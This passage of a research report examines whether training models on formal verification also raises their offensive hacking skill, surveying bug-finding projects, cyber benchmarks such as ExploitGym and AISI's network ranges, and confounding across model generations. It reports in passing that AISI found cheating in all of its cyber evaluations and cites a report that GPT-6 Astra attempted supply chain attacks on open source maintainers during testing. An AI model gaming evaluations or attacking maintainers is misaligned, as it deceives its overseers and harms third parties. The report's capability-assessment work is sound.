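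Few people run the libraries under those conditions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users have x86 or ARM processors and load the libraries together with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs used musl, a much simpler C library. A function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V and 316 in the version of glibc that Leip's team had to deal with.

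Leip's team, from the security companies Zellic and V12, has started to close this gap by using frontier models to help prove a security property of a complete program running on x86 with glibc. The theorem still assumes one specific processor and no outside interference with the program, and it allows the program to crash while starting up.

These limits weaken the guarantees much more than they weaken the bug reports. A proof about RISC-V does not apply to a phone with an ARM processor. But most mistakes in a library's source code are present whichever processor it is compiled for, and a developer can confirm a mistake by running the library on an ordinary computer.

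Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the entry points that needed no changes to the code, along with the specifications of the entry points it failed to prove, and has invited others to check its work. Outsiders can therefore confirm many of the theorems. The release is less helpful for judging the bug search, because the published proofs cover entry points where Claude found nothing to fix.

### Bug counts in other projects

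The number of bugs that verification uncovers varies widely. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the individual bytes of the compiled kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and was not designed for verification. The proof has about 1.6 million lines. The researchers found 11 bugs in the kernel, roughly one for every 600 lines of code, and some of them would make it crash.

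They also found a bug in the formal RISC-V processor model that their theorems depend on. Rocq could not have caught it, because its checker accepts the model as given.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a project in which verification specialists proved that certain memory errors can't occur in selected functions of the library that almost every Rust program uses. They found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but they did find incorrect results from some arithmetic operations, missing warnings on unsafe functions and comments that misdescribed what callers must guarantee.

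The paper attributes the lack of vulnerabilities to the library's existing tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the libraries in Anthropic's project had also been tested heavily. Many OSS-Fuzz libraries are written in C or C++, where memory errors are much easier to make than in Rust. A team that verifies well-made code will mostly confirm that it is correct, so the number of bugs found depends on the software at least as much as on the skill of whoever writes the proofs. Comparing two models by the number of bugs they found in different projects is therefore risky.

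Attempts at proof can also reveal mistakes before there is a program to test. The developers of the Monad blockchain wanted to be sure that accounts could always pay their transaction fees. According to category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, they began to model the rule meant to ensure this in Rocq when they had only a design document and no code to fuzz, and they found a flaw in the design within a few weeks. Their proof at that stage covered only the model, and they later proved that the real C++ function matches it.

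### Finding bugs without a proof

Some of the benefit may come from writing down a precise property, even if no one proves it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that uses Claude to read a Python package and infer general properties its functions should have. The agent then tests each property on many generated inputs, as a fuzzer would, looking for one that violates it, but doesn't attempt a proof. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and pandas, which are widely used for scientific computing, and the developers have fixed several.

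Like Leanstral, Maaz and colleagues' agent guesses what properties the code should have and then looks for a violation. Leanstral needs a proof to establish the violation, while the agent only needs to run the program. Neither team compared the two methods on the same software. If both found similar bugs, that would suggest that skill at writing proofs adds little to bug finding and that most of the work is choosing good properties.

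Formal specifications ought to help most with logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work, for instance by giving one user access to another's files. These bugs usually don't cause a crash, so a fuzzer has no sign that anything went wrong. A specification could make them detectable by stating the rule explicitly.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The researchers tested them on historical bugs and also looked for unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best. Anthropic's summary doesn't state whether any of the four used formal specifications, so the result is not evidence for or against using them. The result does suggest that a strong model can find logic bugs without an elaborate procedure, which makes it less likely that formal proof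 is necessary for the skill.

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads development of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, described a more informal effort with few precautions, in which he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits. The model described the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. From a couple of short prompts, it proposed 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations.

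### What the proofs are worth to a defender

People who build verification tools see these results mainly as good news for defence. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* begins with Firefox, where Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, a formal verification company, finds this alarming because attackers can use the same models and need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all. Defenders who keep patching can never be sure they have found every bug, but they can prove that a certain kind of fault is absent, at least in the code and conditions the proof covers.

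Anthropic similarly argues that because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, the standard defences are no longer enough and developers need ways to prove that their code is free of bugs. On this view, defenders gain more than attackers from training models on verification, even if it also makes the models better at finding flaws, because only defenders have a use for a finished proof.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) responded to Cherny's post. Both work at Runtime Verification, another verification company. They accept that the bugs were real and think that combining AI with formal methods is an excellent way to find more. But they deny that a run like Cherny's can show that the code is correct, because when a language model writes the formal description, the specification and the proof, the checker examines only the proof.

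A formal description of a program may not match the program. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models write TLA+ descriptions of real systems. Frontier models' descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. In one case, Claude was asked to describe how a particular database keeps several computers in agreement, but it essentially reproduced a description from the original research paper on the method. The result passed every check but had little to do with the database.

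The specification may also be wrong in ways that make it easier to prove. One of their examples starts from the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9.) A language model translated this into Lean but declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption worked like `assume false` and made the false statement provable. The same thing can happen in a program. If someone added the precondition `a.Length < 0` to the linear search, Dafny would accept any postcondition, because no array has a negative length.

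Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus report that one agent got 89.5% of its translations of graduate-level mathematics to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, other models used to check them missed a quarter of the faults.

Anthropic and Theorem's project avoids much of this criticism. Its theorems are about the compiled program itself, so no language model had to describe the code, and developers had written the fuzz tests before the project began. Keles approves of this approach and of how carefully the announcement states its limits, but thinks the approach solves only a small part of the problem. People still have to trust the formal models of the processor and Linux, and such models can contain bugs, like the one the xv6 team found in its processor model. Keles would like people to stop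 calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about it.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, illustrates both positions by fuzzing an implementation of zlib that has a correctness proof in Lean. According to passages quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs, done with Claude's help, found no memory errors in the verified code. The author did find two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on, so an attacker could have bypassed the proof's guarantees.

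The objections matter much less to someone who is only looking for bugs. A wrong specification can make a defender's proof worthless without anyone noticing, because the checker still accepts it. In a bug search, a wrong specification either hides a bug or produces a false alarm, and running the program on the suspected input will usually expose the false alarm. About three quarters of Leanstral's flags were wrong, but it still found five new bugs. Guarantees with that error rate would be useless. A model's formal reasoning may therefore help people find flaws, whether to fix or exploit them, well before it is reliable enough to show that software is safe.

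## Whether verification-trained models have been tested for offensive skill

Apparently nobody has directly tested verification-trained models for offensive skill. The papers and announcements for six of the main models or model families, checked on 5 December 2026, report no security benchmark scores, attempts to write exploits or simulated intrusions. The closest to such a test was Mistral AI's bug search with Leanstral 1.5, which covered only the first stage of an attack.

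The table lists only what the developers published. "None found" in the security column means the main results include no test of offensive skill. The check did not cover the public leaderboards of security benchmarks, so the table would omit any scores that outside testers posted there.

| Model | Parameters | Weights released? | Tested on | Security test | Statement about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
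| Ma and colleagues' Qwen models | 1.7 to 35 billion | No release mentioned | Dafny, Nagini and Verus programs; patches for Python projects | None found | Names mistaken specifications as the risk |
| Sun and colleagues' TopoVerus | 32 billion | Yes | 471 Verus problems | None found | Foresees no direct harm |
| Yan and colleagues' Re:Form | 0.5 to 14 billion | Yes | Dafny specifications; six bug patterns | None found | Discusses human disempowerment, not cyberattacks |
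| Tan's Dafny models | 7 and 30 billion | No release mentioned | Dafny programs | None found | None found, though AI attacks are a motive for the work |
| He and colleagues' seL4 prover | 1.7 and 7 billion | Code and data released; weights not mentioned | Isabelle proofs | None found | None found |
| Mistral AI's Leanstral 1.5 | 119 billion, about 6 billion active | Yes | Lean mathematics; bug search in 57 Rust repositories | None found, apart from the bug search | None in the announcement |

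The table omits AlphaVerus and ProofCoder because they are scaffolding around other developers' models. ProofCoder, for example, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol, so a security test of it would mostly measure the skill of those two models.

The table also leaves out SAFE, the F* models and the best-known open Lean provers, whose publications were checked in less detail. Their best-known results all measure how many theorems they can prove.

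### The closest results

Leanstral's bug search is evidence of skill at finding flaws, but Mistral AI did not report how many of the bugs an attacker could exploit. The total number of bugs in the 57 repositories is also unknown, so there is no success rate to compare with another model's.

Leanstral would be a good candidate for a security test. It was trained as a coding agent, which is how models usually work in such tests. It can also work on long tasks. During its proof about AVL trees, it filled its context window 22 times and continued each time.

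Yan and colleagues tried something similar on a much smaller scale. They took six common kinds of bug in Python-style programs, translated the programs into Dafny and had a trained Re:Form model write specifications for them. Three of the programs verified against their new specifications. Dafny rejected the other three because it could not prove that the code did what it was meant to do.

Both outcomes can reveal a bug. Suppose a function divides by the length of a list. A specification may require the list to be non-empty, and the function then verifies, but the new precondition warns that an empty list would make it fail. Other bugs show up when the specification describes the intended result. Here is an invented example, a faulty function for absolute values:

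```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  if x < -1 { y := -x; } else { y := x; }
}
```

The function returns -1 when `x` is -1, so Dafny cannot prove the postcondition `y >= 0`. The model has to guess what the programmer intended in order to write that postcondition. A model that only described the code's behaviour would have missed the bug, because its postcondition would have allowed -1.

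That kind of guess is useful for finding flaws in real software. But six small examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and Yan and colleagues describe the study as qualitative. They present it as a way to expose hidden assumptions during ordinary development.

Several other teams tested their models on proofs about security. In Afonso and colleagues' set of competition programs, 30 of the 200 proof obligations are to show that a signed integer calculation cannot overflow. Such overflows can lead to vulnerabilities. Rango, whose small model was trained specifically on Coq proofs, proved four of these 30, and ProofCoder proved 25 using GPT-6 Sol.

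In this test, only a complete proof counts as a success. If one of the five remaining programs could overflow, a model that identified this would get no credit. ProofCoder can give up when it predicts that further search is pointless, but that counts as a failure whatever the reason.

TopoVerus also deals with overflow warnings. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a function cubes every number in a list, and its precondition guarantees that each cube fits into 32 bits. Verus still warns of a possible overflow because the loop invariants don't repeat that guarantee. TopoVerus works through the list 10, 20, 30, finds no overflow, and concludes that the proof lacks a fact about the size of the numbers.

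This diagnosis is correct and would help someone sort false alarms from real faults. But TopoVerus was not trained on the opposite case, in which the warning is right and the program is unsafe.

The test set for He and colleagues' seL4 prover includes theorems about information flow, which help to show that one program cannot learn another's secrets through the kernel. The prover outperformed the other methods on these theorems and on the rest of seL4. Human experts had already proved the theorems, and conventional tools, not the language model, look for counterexamples during the search.

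Tan built Dalek-Bench, a Lean benchmark, from the verification of a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. Preliminary results on it were weak. Like the overflow and information-flow proofs, it measures whether a model can help secure important code, whereas an attacker would need to find where a security property of that code fails.

### What the developers write about misuse

Sun and colleagues write in the TopoVerus paper's short ethics statement that they foresee no direct negative effects on society, and that their models are trained on verification tasks and "are not designed for generating harmful content".

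The statement accurately describes the models' purpose, but it is weak evidence about what they can do. Claude Mythos Preview became good at finding vulnerabilities without explicit security training, so a model can acquire offensive skill that nobody designed into it. Mythos is far more capable than TopoVerus, which may well have no offensive skill worth worrying about. Supporting that conclusion would take a security test rather than a description of the training tasks.

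"Harmful content" is also an awkward phrase for this risk because it usually refers to text that is dangerous or offensive in itself. An accurate description of a flaw in a program helps a developer repair it and an attacker exploit it, so the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked.

In an appendix passage headed "Intended use and misuse", Ma and colleagues expect a developer to supply the specification and the verifier to check the result. The risk they name is that people will trust a proof too much, treating the specification as a complete account of what the program should do. This is a serious problem that caused trouble in many of the projects described above. They do not discuss there whether training a model to reason about code, use tools and repair real projects might make it better at attacking software.

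In the broader impact statement for Re:Form, Yan and colleagues concede that removing people from training might seem to speed up human disempowerment, the gradual loss of human control over important decisions. They reply that formal specifications could help people oversee AI systems, because a machine could check complex claims without constant human attention. They don't discuss cyberattacks in the statement.

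Unlike the others, Tan's thesis opens with cyberattacks. Tan describes a spying campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and cites an IBM estimate that AI played some part in about one in six corporate data breaches in 2025. Tan presents formal verification as a stronger defence than testing and code review.

If Tan's explanation of Mythos's skill is right, a better understanding of code and better reasoning could also make Tan's own models somewhat better at attacks. The experiments measure only how well the models and the surrounding software produce verified programs and proofs.

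Mistral AI's announcement of Leanstral 1.5 does not discuss misuse. The instructions on the model card, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, include the line `safety = "neutral"`. This is a setting in the configuration file for the agent software that runs the model, not an assessment of the model's capabilities.

### Why the tests are missing

The simplest explanation for the lack of offensive testing is academic custom. Researchers who propose a better way to write proofs compare it with earlier methods, and reviewers expect the same benchmarks that earlier papers used. Many also regard verification as part of computer security. Afonso and colleagues, for example, list their paper under "Security and privacy", although all its experiments are about proofs. Researchers who are trying to make software safer may not think to test whether their model could help attack it.

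Some of the models would also be hard to test fairly. He and colleagues trained their model to read an Isabelle proof state and write a single next step. Re:Form writes Dafny without reasoning in ordinary language, and after reinforcement learning with a reward for variety, about 80% of its outputs continued after the program was complete. TopoVerus always answers with a counterexample, a repair plan and a program, and its fine-tuning examples were at most 8,192 tokens long. A security test may require a model to read a large project and run dozens of commands, so a score of zero could mean that the model couldn't handle the test's format, whatever its security skill.

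Most of the models are also small, and may be too weak for the tests to detect a change. The specialised software engineering models scored close to zero on CyberGym. If a model scored that low both before and after verification training, the comparison would reveal little about the training's effect.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, every model of 14 billion parameters or fewer verified under 3.4% of the annotation repair problems in SWE-Proof. Even on DafnyBench, the mid-sized models often wrote correct invariants but ran out of turns before finishing the proof.

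In one logged attempt, a model had to prove that a program correctly reports whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. It had suitable invariants by its second turn, but spent the rest of the attempt failing to get Dafny to verify that the first `i` elements are the whole array when `i` equals the array's length. In at least two of those turns, it stopped mid-reasoning without giving a command. Breaking into a network takes many more steps, and a failed step often gives less helpful feedback.

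Size and format don't explain every case, though. DeepSeek's Lean prover has 671 billion parameters, according to Yan and colleagues. Leanstral can already work as an agent, and so can Ma and colleagues' largest model, which had a command line when it wrote patches for real projects. Cost is also unlikely to have been the main obstacle for Ma and colleagues. Their project used about 30,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training it.

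#### Company safety frameworks

Large AI companies have policies, called safety frameworks, under which they test their own most capable models for dangerous skills, including hacking. These policies bind only the companies that adopt them, so they don't apply to a university group that downloads an open model and trains it further.

Most of the models in the table are existing models that were later trained on verification. Any tests of offensive skill that companies ran before releasing the original models therefore measured them before that training.

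Work inside a large company can also fall outside such rules. Ma and colleagues' paper has eight authors, six of them at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon, but they built on another company's open models. Their best model still did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at writing proof annotations. A rule that applies only to a company's most capable models, judged by general ability or training compute, would probably not cover it.

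Such rules are sensible because testing takes effort and the strongest general-purpose models are likely to be the most dangerous. But specialised training can greatly improve one skill while leaving the model unremarkable in others. Whether a framework would catch this depends on whether it treats a further-trained model as a new one that needs its own tests, or relies on the original model's results.

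### What can be inferred without tests

The developers had ordinary reasons for not running offensive skill tests, so the lack of tests doesn't suggest hidden danger, though it doesn't show that the models are harmless either. Outsiders have to infer offensive skill from the starting model's abilities and from how training changed other skills.

The second kind of evidence is a poor guide. Even within Verus, gains on one kind of problem don't always carry over to another. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their model with counterexamples instead of prose explanations, it solved 23 of 26 general verification problems rather than 12, but only five of 53 tasks from real systems software rather than eight. The small drop could be chance, but the systems tasks showed no gain like the one on general problems. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have expected too much from the model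 on systems code, which is closer to what attackers deal with.

Training can also make a model worse at what it is meant to learn, as happened when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their model on finished proofs. So a verification-trained model might have lost some of the flexibility that an attack requires, and have less offensive skill than the model it started from.

Other evidence reduces the concern about the smaller models. An attacker can choose any available model, and a general-purpose one will often be better. On those 53 systems tasks, even the fully trained TopoVerus did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. It would be surprising if a specialised model that far behind on proofs about systems code were ahead of current frontier models at attacking such code.

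Companies can monitor the people who use their models online and refuse some requests, but they can't do this when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The more relevant comparison for TopoVerus, Re:Form and Leanstral is therefore with other open models of similar cost. Nobody has published such a comparison of offensive skill.

Outside researchers can run the missing tests on these three models without asking permission. For the others in the table, the developers would have to release the weights or run the tests themselves. Ma and colleagues could still test their models before deciding whether to release them, but Leanstral's weights are already public, so a worrying result would come too late to prevent its release.

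## What tests of general-purpose models show about the two skills

General-purpose models have undergone extensive offensive security testing, and several also have published verification scores. Checking whether the models that write the best proofs are also the best attackers gives only weak evidence about a connection between the two skills, because the security tests measure very different things and new models tend to improve at almost everything at once.

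### Tests on single programs

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small, specially prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Wang and colleagues, who built CyberGym, argue that such challenges are too idealised to reflect the complexity of real software. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge at the first attempt, so Cybench can no longer be used to compare strong models.

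CyberGym's 1,507 reproduction tasks use real software, with a median of about 387,000 lines of code. Human experts need roughly five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report. A model's score depends heavily on the information it is given at the start. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the vulnerabilities when given a short description and 3.5% without one.

The score also depends on how much reasoning the model is allowed to do. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of the vulnerabilities with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extended reasoning. The 22.0% was the best result in the paper, but GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

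CyberGym seems to measure a skill that is useful outside the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues had two models search 431 open-source projects without any vulnerability descriptions, GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 found seven. GPT-5 also scored higher on the benchmark, though two models are too few to establish a general relationship.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 898 vulnerabilities come from ordinary programs, from V8 (the part of Chrome and related browsers that runs JavaScript) and from the Linux kernel. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per vulnerability, with standard defences switched off. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved:

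| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total | Total with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

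The totals count only attacks that used the flaw in the task. In all, Claude Mythos Preview reached the secret value 226 times and GPT-5.5 reached it 210 times, often through a different flaw that the model had found itself. The two models are almost level by that measure. GPT-5.5 was also better on the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues regard as the hardest of the three areas. Even within exploitation, then, the models' ranking depends on which attacks are counted and which area is tested.

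The two-hour limit held back the strongest model. In a longer test of up to six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

The models achieved these results with their makers' safety filters removed. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits.

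### Tests on simulated networks

Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that benchmarks barely covered the later steps of an intrusion, such as installing software on the victim's machines and controlling it remotely. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, that cover more of an attack. According to AISI, experts built these networks, and a model starts with initial access and has to complete the rest of the attack by itself.

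The Last Ones is a 32-step range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference from the earlier 3 of 10 could easily be chance. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

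GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, it scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, Digital Today reports. The two models were very close on both tests in the spring of 2026, but Mythos Preview had a clear lead on ExploitGym's main score.

By December both were well behind. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security than The Last Ones. It aims to test whether a model can discover and exploit its own route through a realistic company network, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

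| Model | Runs in which it solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. A long proof search also requires a model to revise failed ideas many times, so practice at verification might conceivably help with this part of an intrusion. But the test does not show where the behaviour came from, and ordinary training as a coding agent would explain it equally well.

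The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and it notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on.

Even so, AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

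Irregular, an outside evaluator, found a similar jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware, rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra also has a perfect score on ExploitBench, a different benchmark from ExploitGym.

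Openly available models are more relevant to verification training because researchers usually start from one. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed models released four to seven months earlier. A group that trained one of these on proofs would start with a model that already had measurable offensive skill, unlike most of the small models described in earlier sections.

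The same page reports that AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Verification benchmarks have a similar problem with assumptions and empty specifications, so both kinds of score need checking before anyone compares them.

### The same models' verification scores

A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, would be the best place to find both kinds of score, because the same team would have run both tests on the same version of the model. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have used CyberGym in system cards, according to Wang and colleagues. It is unclear whether any of those cards also includes a benchmark of machine-checked verification.

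Scores from separate publications can still be paired. The verification results below come from the teams led by Bursuc, Ma, Breen, Xie and Serbanuta, whose benchmarks appeared earlier:

| Model | Verification | Offensive test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.9% of vericoding tasks in Verus, five attempts | 22.0% of a CyberGym sample |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.6% of held-out DafnyBench problems, writing code and proof | 7 of 898 in ExploitGym |
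| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% of DafnyBench, up to 20 attempts | 12 of 898 in ExploitGym |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.8% of VeriContest proofs, one attempt | 120 of 898 in ExploitGym |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 sampled VeriContest theorems, in Lean | 11 of 11 completed runs on Zero Energy |

Results from the three models with ExploitGym scores don't show whether the two skills are separable or conflict, because the models' verification scores come from tests that aren't comparable. The two models with very high verification scores were poor at exploitation, while GPT-5.5, which had a low verification score, was good at it. But GPT-5.5 scored its 13.8% on VeriContest, which is much harder than DafnyBench, and beat nine other models there, so the low score doesn't mean that it is worse at proofs than Claude Opus 4.7.

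The low exploitation scores are also misleading as a measure of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed for each ExploitGym task, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 used 67 minutes and solved twice as many tasks. Wang and colleagues read the logs and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was impossible to exploit. Their scores may therefore reflect a lack of persistence rather than a lack of skill. GPT-5.4 declined tasks on safety grounds 36 times, and GLM-5.1 did so 23 times.

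The table shows that a model can be excellent at writing Dafny proofs and still produce very few working exploits under ordinary test conditions, so a high verification score is not a reliable sign of offensive skill. A model can also be very good at both, as GPT-6 Astra is. Neither result shows how more training on proofs would affect a particular model.

### The problem of confounding

Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these difficulties, because the tests can stay the same. The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview is a good example. The coding and mathematics scores below come from Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, and the Firefox results from Claw Times:

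| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing real software issues) | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical olympiad) | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| ExploitGym | 15 | 157 |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 |

The Firefox figures count successful attempts, not distinct flaws. Adaptive Security says that Mythos Preview wrote exploits for four Firefox bugs, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

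The later model was far better than the earlier one at both mathematical proof and exploitation, but this doesn't show that learning to prove things made it better at attacks. Its ability to repair ordinary software also improved, and Anthropic could have changed the model's size, training data and practice at long tasks at the same time. USAMO proofs are written in ordinary language, so a higher score isn't direct evidence of skill at writing verified code.

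This is confounding, in which a third factor makes two things rise together even if neither causes the other. Suppose a developer releases three models, each with twice as much proof training and twice as much coding-agent training as the one before, and only the agent training improves attacks. Offensive scores would still rise in step with proof training, and someone who saw only the scores and the number of proofs would find a perfect correlation even though the proofs did not improve the scores. A fourth model built the same way would not help separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

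Rapid progress makes such coincidences very likely. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Verification scores also rose quickly over much of that period. Almost any two skills that improve this fast will be strongly correlated across models, even if they are unrelated.

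Outsiders could try to adjust for the other causes, for instance by comparing models with equal coding scores but different verification scores. They would need many models tested in the same way, and five loosely matched pairs are far too few. They would also need to know how much verified code each model was trained on.

Differences in test setup can affect scores as much as differences between models. GPT-5's CyberGym score nearly tripled when it could reason for longer. In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview had a file of instructions that the other models did not have. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is much too large for the file to be the main reason, but a difference like this could easily distort a comparison meant to detect a small effect of verification training.

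### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, as quoted by Claw Times, that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have its security abilities, which were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". A month later, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called the model's ability to develop exploits a step-change over earlier frontier models. They were most concerned that it could combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

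If the account is right, general improvements can produce strong offensive skill, so some transfer from verification is plausible. But the account doesn't single out verification. "Code" and "reasoning" cover many kinds of training, and any verified programs or formal proofs would have been only part of it. Anthropic might have seen the same jump without any formal proofs in its training data. The quoted explanation is also an informed judgement rather than an experimental result, because it includes no comparison of models trained with and without a particular kind of training.

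Some summaries overstate Anthropic's claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, for example, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. A model could learn from security articles, published bug reports and repairs of vulnerable code even if no one explicitly tried to make it good at attacks. Such material is common in public code and writing, and it may well have contributed to the model's skill.

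AISI reached a view similar to Anthropic's after testing GPT-5.5. It described offensive skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This is useful support from outside Anthropic and covers models from two developers. But a pattern across successive models has the same confounding problem, so it can't show which part of the general improvement mattered.

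### Transfer from related kinds of training

Controlled before-and-after studies avoid this problem. Such studies of related skills can suggest how far the effects of specialised training usually spread, but they do not replace a direct test of verification and attack skills.

As described earlier, Goedel-Prover-V2's skill at Lean mathematics hardly carried over to Xu and colleagues' software obligations, although both tasks are formal proofs in the same language. This gives reason to doubt that skills transfer automatically. It is only weak evidence that even less would carry over to writing exploits, which is much further from mathematics. The software obligations were hard for the model partly because of their long formulas and unfamiliar definitions, and a security test would present different difficulties.

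The nearest evidence on whether ordinary coding skill carries over to security comes from the specialised software engineering models mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues tested three, SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B, and none reproduced more than 2.0% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities. All three had 32 billion parameters and strong results on SWE-bench, and all used the OpenHands agent software, for which their makers had optimised them.

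Wang and colleagues conclude that such models generalise poorly to security tasks. The result shows that a model can score well on SWE-bench and poorly on CyberGym. But the comparison leaves out the original models from which these three were trained, so it doesn't show whether the specialised training helped or hurt. If a specialised model scored 2.0%, the training would have quadrupled the score of an original model that scored 0.5%, but halved the score of one that scored 4%. Comparing a 32-billion-parameter model with Claude Sonnet 4 also doesn't separate the effect of specialised training from that of general ability.

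#### SecureVibe

In a better-controlled study, *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 35B to write software that works and resists attack. They tested the original model and the trained versions with the same agent software, and averaged three runs of each.

The training data mixed four kinds of task. In 505 examples the model added ordinary features to software, and in another 938 it did so with guidance about a particular security risk. In 95 it identified a feature's security requirements before writing any code. In the remaining 110 it was asked to write tests that distinguish a vulnerable version of a program from a secure one.

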